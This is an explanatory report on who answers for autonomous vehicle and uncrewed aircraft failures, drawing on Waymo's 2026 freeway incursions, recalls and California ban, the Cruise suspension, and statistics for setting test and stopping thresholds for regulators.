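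Aviation tolerates some vagueness of this kind because investigators are good at working out afterwards why people made a decision, and the industry encourages people to admit mistakes. Those reasons are weaker for software, which can't reliably explain its decisions. An operator should therefore put the developer's duties in writing before the first flight, including a duty to hand over test records and help with investigations.

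The FAA's proposed drone rules, known as Part 108, would move duties from the pilot to the operator. Companies now generally need individual permission to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight. Under the proposal, the company would obtain a permit or certificate. It would appoint a supervisor responsible for the whole operation and coordinators to oversee flights, none of whom would need a pilot's licence.

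The final Part 108 rule was not out on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The White House office that reviews regulations had had it since 10 July. The rule won't settle who answers for an uncrewed Caravan, because the proposal covers low-altitude drones weighing up to 1,320 pounds, and a loaded Caravan weighs more than 8,000. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* describes arguments over how those drones should share the airspace below 400 feet.

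Larger aircraft will need another form of approval, possibly a waiver under a 2024 law that lets the FAA set aside any of its regulations for certain uncrewed flights. Mondaq's *FAA Moves To Activate Section 927 Waiver Authority* reports that new types of operation can qualify and that applicants don't have to show a public benefit. The FAA will still apply the safety test it uses for exemptions.

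Part 108 could also change who is at fault in a collision. According to Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026), drones would have priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. If an aeroplane without a transmitter hit a delivery drone over farmland, the aeroplane's pilot might have broken the law by failing to give way to a drone they could barely see. More than half of the original comments on the proposal were about these priority rules.

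### A software fault and a damaged warehouse

Suppose an uncrewed Cessna Caravan is bringing parcels to an English airport at night while a remote pilot supervises it. A fault in a recent software update makes the aircraft overestimate its height by 100 metres, and it descends through the roof of a warehouse. The pilot has eight seconds between the first warning and the impact. Nobody is hurt, but the repairs and ruined stock cost £12 million.

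The Air Accidents Investigation Branch would look for the cause in order to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. It keeps witness interviews confidential so that people will speak freely. After a jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in 2015, police had to ask the High Court for the investigators' material. The court released cockpit film but not the pilot's interviews.

In the warehouse case, the investigators would need the aircraft's flight data, the exact version of its software, and a recording of what the remote pilot saw and did. The Law Commission wants flight recorders to be mandatory on autonomous drones and on autonomous aircraft that take off vertically. But much of the evidence would be in a control centre and on the developer's servers, so a recorder on board wouldn't be enough.

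The CAA would carry out a separate investigation into whether anyone had broken aviation law.

The warehouse's owner would probably claim on its own insurance first, and its insurer would then take over the claim against the aircraft's owner. British law makes the owner of an aircraft pay for damage on the ground without proof of fault, so the insurer would only have to show that the aircraft caused the damage and prove the cost of the damage. If another company had leased the aircraft from its owner long-term, that company would pay instead.

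Insurance might still not cover all the damage. The minimum cover for damage to third parties depends on an aircraft's weight, and for one the size of a Caravan it is about £7 million, so the owner would have to find the other £5 million. If the owner is a small company whose only asset was the aircraft, the warehouse's insurer may never get that money. The government has promised new insurance rules for novel aircraft, and many of the people the Law Commission consulted thought the minimum should depend on the operation's risk rather than the aircraft's weight. An approver could also require more cover for a route over expensive buildings.

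The aircraft owner's insurer would then try to recover its £7 million from the software developer. A contract might settle this, though developers often limit what they have to pay. Britain's law on defective products wouldn't help with the warehouse, because it covers damage to private property but not to business premises. The new EU directive also excludes property that people use only for professional purposes.

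That leaves negligence, for which the insurer would have to show that the developer failed to take a reasonable precaution. A court weighs the cost of the precaution against the likelihood and size of the harm. Suppose a test that compared the height reading with a second sensor would have cost £20,000, and that an update of this kind has a one in 200 chance of causing a £12 million crash that the test would prevent. The expected saving is £12 million ÷ 200 = £60,000, three times the cost, so a developer that skipped the test was probably negligent. If the chance were one in 10,000, the saving would be only £1,200, and the insurer would probably lose. These numbers are invented, but the developer's test records would help the court estimate real ones.

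The people whose parcels were aboard have separate claims against the airline. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline must pay for cargo damaged on an international flight, but its liability is generally limited by weight, currently to about £27 per kilogram, which is far less than a kilogram of phones is worth. Stovold and Wilson (2026), in *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999*, discuss whether the convention needs amending for pilotless aircraft.

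Nobody died, so no one could face a manslaughter charge. The CAA could prosecute the operator if the operator had broken a safety requirement, for instance by installing the update without the checks in its own manual. It is also an offence to recklessly or negligently let an aircraft endanger people or property, and a manager who knew about the height fault and launched the flight anyway might be guilty. The remote pilot probably wouldn't be, because eight seconds is very little time to understand a wrong height reading and correct it.

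The Law Commission says that the main provision on breaches of safety requirements is unnecessarily complicated, that its defences are unclear, and that prosecutions for such breaches are rare. If the developer had known about the fault and kept quiet, prosecutors might have to rely on general laws against fraud or false statements. Aviation doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the 14-year offence for hiding a car's dangers, and the government would be sensible to create one before large autonomous freighters arrive.

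If the same aircraft had been fully autonomous, the warehouse owner's claim would be unchanged, because it never depended on what the pilot did. There would be no remote pilot to prosecute, so the criminal investigation would concentrate on the companies. In the United States, the NTSB would investigate the crash, but payment could take much longer than in Britain. Most states require the owner of a damaged building to prove that somebody was negligent, so the warehouse's insurer would have to start by arguing about tests and sensors. In Britain, it could leave that argument to the aircraft's insurer.

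## When to grant, limit and withdraw trust

Courts and insurers deal with a crash after it happens, but the authority that permits a driverless service has to decide beforehand how far to trust the vehicle and the company behind it, and revise that decision as incident reports come in.

### Relying on a car and trusting a company

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trust from mere reliance. When we trust someone, we count on their good will and give them some discretion over something we care about, so they can betray us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours merely relied on his daily walk, which was so punctual that they could tell the time by it. If he had overslept one day, they might have been late and annoyed, but he would not have let them down, because he had never offered to keep time for them.

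By this test, a passenger relies on a Waymo car but has to trust Waymo. The car has no good will to count on, while the company has discretion over the passenger's safety because it decides when new software is ready, when to pull the cars off a road and how much to tell regulators.

Fines and lawsuits are not enough to keep a company in line, because regulators can only fine it for what they find out, and the company knows far more about its cars than they do. Even if a company, like its cars, has no good will, regulators at some point have to count on its staff to tell them things they didn't know to ask about.

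In *Automation*, a set of talk slides, Bryant Walker Smith treats the company as the driver ("Companies will drive AVs"). He thinks a trustworthy company explains what it is doing and why it believes that to be reasonably safe. It promises to sell only what it reasonably believes is safe, to be candid about its limits and failures, and to put things right when it fails. It also keeps these promises, which it can do even when its technology has failed.

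Baier also proposed a test of healthy trust, roughly that it would survive each side knowing what the other was counting on. A robotaxi company that counts on passengers not hearing about its near misses would fail this test. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, seems to accept something similar. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Mawakana said in 2025 she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi as long as companies are transparent about safety.

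### Matching trust to ability

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See call trust "calibrated" when it matches what a machine can do. People who trust a machine too much use it where it will fail, as when somebody watches television at the wheel of a test car. Too little trust leaves a good machine unused. Somebody who is afraid of robotaxis and gets a lift home from an exhausted friend may be making this mistake.

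Lee and See describe three kinds of evidence that people can base trust on: performance, which is what the machine has done so far and how reliably; process, which is how it works and whether that suits the situation; and purpose, which is what its designers built it to do. For freeway driving, the relevant performance is the car's record at freeway speeds, which is much shorter than its record on city streets. Process includes how the software ranks hazards and how the company tests a release. The purpose of a taxi service includes getting passengers to the airport quickly, which can conflict with caution. An uncrewed freighter has hardly any performance record, so its approver has to rely on process and purpose.

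Trust can also be too coarse. Lee and See point out that it should distinguish between a machine's functions and change when its abilities change. A well-informed passenger might readily cross Phoenix in a Waymo but refuse a night trip along a freeway with roadworks, and should reconsider both choices after a software update.

### What the public thinks, and what a ride changes

Most Americans have little trust in driverless cars. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 71 per cent said they would be uncomfortable riding in one, and only 7 per cent said they would be very or extremely comfortable (Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026)). In 2025, the motoring organisation AAA found that 13 per cent of drivers would trust a self-driving car, up from 9 per cent a year earlier (CollisionWeek's *AAA Reports Fear of Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*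 (2025)). In YouGov's eight-country study, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, Britons were the most wary, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars.

In Pew's survey, 40 per cent of people who had ridden in an autonomous vehicle were very or extremely comfortable with the idea, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. But people who were already comfortable are more likely to book a ride, so the gap doesn't show how much the ride changed anyone's mind.

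When Cox Automotive asked riders directly, 83 per cent said their view had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026). That is better evidence, although it depends on people remembering what they used to think. Among non-riders, J.D. Power (2024) found that 34 per cent of those in cities with robotaxis were confident about riding in a self-driving vehicle, compared with 20 per cent overall. These non-riders hadn't selected themselves by booking a ride, so familiarity probably does build some trust, unless robotaxi cities have more people who like new technology.

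The Cox figures may be unreliable. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports that 18 per cent of Cox's respondents had used a robotaxi, which would be nearly 50 million adults. But Waymo provides only about 26 million rides a year, many of them to the same people. Pew's figure of 5 per cent is much more plausible.

A pleasant ride is weak evidence of safety. With ordinary human drivers, a passenger would be in about one injury crash every 62,000 trips the length of an average Waymo ride. So a hundred smooth trips show that the car brakes gently and finds the right door, but they provide almost no evidence of how it handles a police roadblock.

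Living among autonomous vehicles doesn't convince everyone that they are safe, either. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports that 36 per cent of people surveyed in Austin considered them safe, though the survey was run by a group campaigning for tighter rules. Another such group found that requiring companies to meet minimum government safety requirements would address the concerns of 61 per cent of Americans (Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *New Polling Data Shows Overwhelming Support for Safeguards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). Many people's trust in the cars therefore seems to depend on who checks them.

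### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, starting with riders who had opted in to new features. Baron reports that before the launch, Waymo's engineering director Pierre Kreitmann said that construction and police activity, among other things, can be different on freeways, and that the company had studied all these cases and made sure its cars could handle them. Philip Koopman warned that miles driven at low speed don't necessarily predict what happens at high speed.

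| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 20 April | Waymo begins its review and then restricts freeway driving until it has improved how the cars respond to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again, until it finds the causes |
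| 8 June | Waymo's safety board decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 16 to 29 June | The cars receive new software, and some return to freeways from 25 June |
| 29 July | Passengers can take freeway rides again, first in Phoenix |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides nationwide |
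| 19 November | Waymo files a recall over closed freeway lanes, with the remedy still unfinished |

The information on events up to June comes from Waymo's own account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix* gives the date of the July return, and *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) gives the dates of the November incidents and the ban.

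The June software was supposed to recognise freeway construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo tested it in simulation and on the road. Its first recall filing with NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy in one vague sentence. The fuller description is dated 2 July, a week after cars started returning to freeways. Federal law allowed this because a company doesn't need NHTSA's approval before it releases a fix.

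Waymo was even vaguer with the public. In May it said it had paused freeway rides "to integrate recent technical learnings into our software", according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026). One passenger, Elliot Slade, had just ridden through a construction zone with police in pursuit, and told CBS News he had expected to die. The company's statement was far less candid than Bryant Walker Smith has in mind, though it wasn't false.

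Waymo defends its wider record, especially its low rate of serious crashes. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* reports that the company described the dangerous manoeuvres CNN collected as "largely isolated incidents". In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, a spokesperson calls recalls "standard steps" as the company moves into more complex driving. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

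California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) based its order on repeated incidents. CBS News reports that the department objected to "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment present, and that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over the ones in May.

The DMV has the stronger argument. Waymo's crash statistics come from surface streets and leave out every incursion that doesn't end in a collision. At least 16 cars drove into freeway roadworks between April and November, apparently without hurting anyone. Even if each incursion had a one in six chance of injuring somebody, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of no injuries in 16 incursions ((5/6)¹⁶ ≈ 0.054), so the lack of injuries can't rule out a risk of that size. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, doubts that the car at the traffic break would have done much harm, since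 Waymos are good at avoiding collisions. But he has seen a single trooper hold back six lanes, and a car that gets past a trooper doing this will reach a road that workers believe is empty.

The order was also narrow. The DMV excluded freeways from Waymo's permit but left the city service alone (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). On Lee and See's account, this would be the right response to a system with a strong record on one kind of road and a recurring fault on another.

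### How many clean encounters support a claimed fix

To be allowed back on freeways, Waymo has to convince the DMV that its next fix works. One way is to send the cars past many closures with a specialist at the wheel.

Suppose a corrected car still enters a closed lane in a fraction *p* of the closures it meets. The chance that it gets through *n* closures without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 in 100, the chance of 300 clean encounters is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. So after 300 in a row, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. The same sum for 1 in 1,000 gives about 3,000 encounters. (This is the rule of three, applied to encounters instead of miles.)

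| Claimed failure rate | Encounters needed with no failure | Encounters needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

The target failure rate depends on the size of the fleet. If Waymo's cars encountered 100 freeway closures a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still put a car among the workers every ten days on average. Twenty test cars that each pass five closures a night could collect 3,000 encounters in a month, but would need ten months to collect 30,000.

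The July fix might have passed the shorter test. At 100 closures a day, the fleet would have met about 9,900 between the return of passengers on 29 July and the incursions on 5 November. If we count those three cars as one failure, since they entered the same closure, the failure rate was about 1 in 9,900. At that rate, the chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a mistake is roughly three in four. Nobody outside Waymo knows how many closures its cars actually met, and the company should publish the number.

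An examiner also has to treat 300 trips past the same row of cones as closer to one encounter than to 300. When the specialist takes over early, engineers have to work out from the recording whether the car would have gone in, and count it as a failure if so. A change to the relevant software restarts the count. The sample should include ramp signs, moving police cars and gaps between cones, because Waymo's cars have failed with each.

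### How Cruise lost its permits

California gave Waymo and its rival Cruise, owned by General Motors, permits for commercial service on the same day in September 2021 (California DMV (2021)), but Cruise lost its permit two years later.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

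Cruise met DMV officials the next day and played them a video. The officials said they saw only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown everything. Lawyers the company later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the whole video in some meetings. They also found that Cruise's staff knew about the dragging but never mentioned it aloud.

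The DMV heard about the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. Eleven days later it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise soon stopped driverless operations everywhere, and its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

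Cruise had kept its permits for three weeks after the crash. Concealment doesn't fully explain the suspension, because the dragging was alarming in itself. But another driver had caused the first impact, and if Cruise had given an honest account, the DMV could have chosen a milder response, such as letting the cars run once Cruise had stopped them from pulling over after a collision. Officials rely on the company's reports to know whether a limit like that is working. Once they couldn't believe those reports, a full suspension was the only safe choice.

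A crash can quickly end a company's permission to operate. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg. But Waymo has had far more incidents than Cruise had when California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, and Waymo still has its permit for city streets.

### A procedure for permission

These cases suggest five steps, which work best if everyone agrees on them before the first passenger or parcel is aboard.

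An autonomous vehicle service starts small. Under California's 2026 rules, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one, covering at least 50,000 miles in each phase for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, before it can apply for commercial deployment. It must also submit a safety case, according to California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. Fifty thousand miles is far too few to compare crash rates, but enough to expose gross faults. The California DMV's (2025) proposed text also required the company to certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the operating domain named in the permit. A company that wants to add freeways could repeat a similar sequence, starting on a few routes in dry weather at hours with no planned roadworks.

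The company and the regulator then write down what will stop the service, because after an incident a company has strong reasons to treat it as a one-off. Koopman points out that Waymo needs freeways to reach airports, a large part of its potential business (WPXI, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). Andrew Hawkins of The Verge says the service is unprofitable and "burning billions of Google's money" (KJZZ, *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why*, 2026).

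Arithmetic can help set the trigger. Suppose the permit allows one incursion in 10,000 closures, and the fleet meets 3,000 closures a month. A fleet that just meets the standard will have two or more separate incursions in about 4 per cent of months. A rule that stops freeway service after two incursions in a month would halt an acceptable fleet by mistake only about once in two years. The trigger should be lower for more serious events. If one entry into active roadworks had been enough to stop freeway driving in Phoenix, Waymo would have stopped after 11 April, and the five incursions on 19 April would not have happened.

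Incident reporting has to be compulsory and cover more than crashes. NHTSA opened its investigation of the Santa Monica collision because of a mandatory crash report. Companies don't have to file one when a car drives through roadworks without hitting anything, and the public learned of several such incidents from passengers' videos. A better rule would also cover incidents involving closed roads, police directions and stopped school buses, and require companies to report how often their cars encounter each.

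Someone outside the company then checks each remedy before the service resumes. Waymo's fixes for its school bus and freeway problems both failed, and in both cases the company had judged for itself that the cars were ready. The NTSB investigates thoroughly, but Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects its final report on the incidents to take one to two years, and regulators can ignore its recommendations. Aviation has a better model, which the FAA followed after the two 737 MAX crashes. It kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, and its own pilots flew the corrected version before airlines could use it again.

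The last step is a test for restoring trust, with a pass mark that the regulator sets before seeing the results. California's order specifies which abilities Waymo must demonstrate, but the DMV hasn't published how many encounters it wants or what failure rate it would accept.

| Step | Who can impose it on cars in the United States | Who can impose it on cargo aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Limited start | The state. California's DMV grants the permit and its utilities regulator approves passenger service, while Texas accepts a company's own written statement | The FAA |
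| Stopping conditions | The state, as a term of the permit, or the company voluntarily | The FAA |
| Incident reports | NHTSA for crashes, and states for other incidents | The NTSB and the FAA |
| Outside check of a remedy | The state, before it lifts a restriction. NHTSA can reopen a recall that hasn't worked | The FAA |
| Test for return | The state | The FAA |

Cities have few of these powers. In California, local emergency officials can order driverless cars out of an area for as long as an incident lasts, and a company that ignores the order may have its permit restricted or suspended, according to Sierra Daily News. Elsewhere, local authorities may only be able to ask a company to limit its service. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while school buses were running, and Koopman reports that Waymo refused.

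### What caution costs

Koopman wants companies to have clear criteria for halting operations when their cars keep breaking a traffic law, and evidence that a fix works before anyone relies on it. He also suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated dangerous driving would lead to a suspension or a smaller operating domain. One of his readers objects that cars might still be worth accepting if they are much safer overall but worse in a few rare situations.

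Delaying driverless cars until they are much safer than human drivers might lead to more deaths, because human driving is so dangerous. Crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in one recent year, according to a count cited by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety. If driverless cars did a tenth of the country's driving and had half the deaths per mile, they would save nearly 2,000 lives a year, so each month of delay in reaching that point would mean about 160 more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared releasing such cars when they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. Early release saved more lives in most of the futures they modelled, and in some of them it saved hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

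That is a strong argument against demanding near perfection before launch, but a much weaker one against pausing one service that keeps making the same mistake. Urban American freeways have roughly 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles driven. If Waymo would otherwise have driven a million freeway miles a week, a six-month pause would leave 26 million miles to human drivers, who would cause about 0.16 deaths. Even if Waymo's cars never killed anyone, it would take about six such pauses to result in one extra death. Specialists can keep testing at the wheel during a pause, so the software can still improve.

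The larger danger is that a pause delays expansion everywhere, but a scandal can do the same. Kalra and Groves recognised that a public backlash against early crashes could change their result. State senator Dave Cortese told Baron that Waymo was gambling on becoming ubiquitous before a tragedy turned people against robotaxis. In less than a month, Cruise went from running a commercial service in San Francisco to operating no driverless cars anywhere. A company that stops for ten weeks and explains why is likely to lose much less time than Cruise did.

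Bryant Walker Smith's demands would cause almost no delay, since a company can publish its failures while its cars keep running. Koopman's points system would cause more delay if it copied the rules for people. California can suspend a driver who collects four points in a year, but Waymo's fleet covers as many miles as about 16,000 ordinary drivers and would reach that total almost at once. A fairer system would count violations per encounter and add a heavy penalty for any that recur after the company claims to have fixed them.
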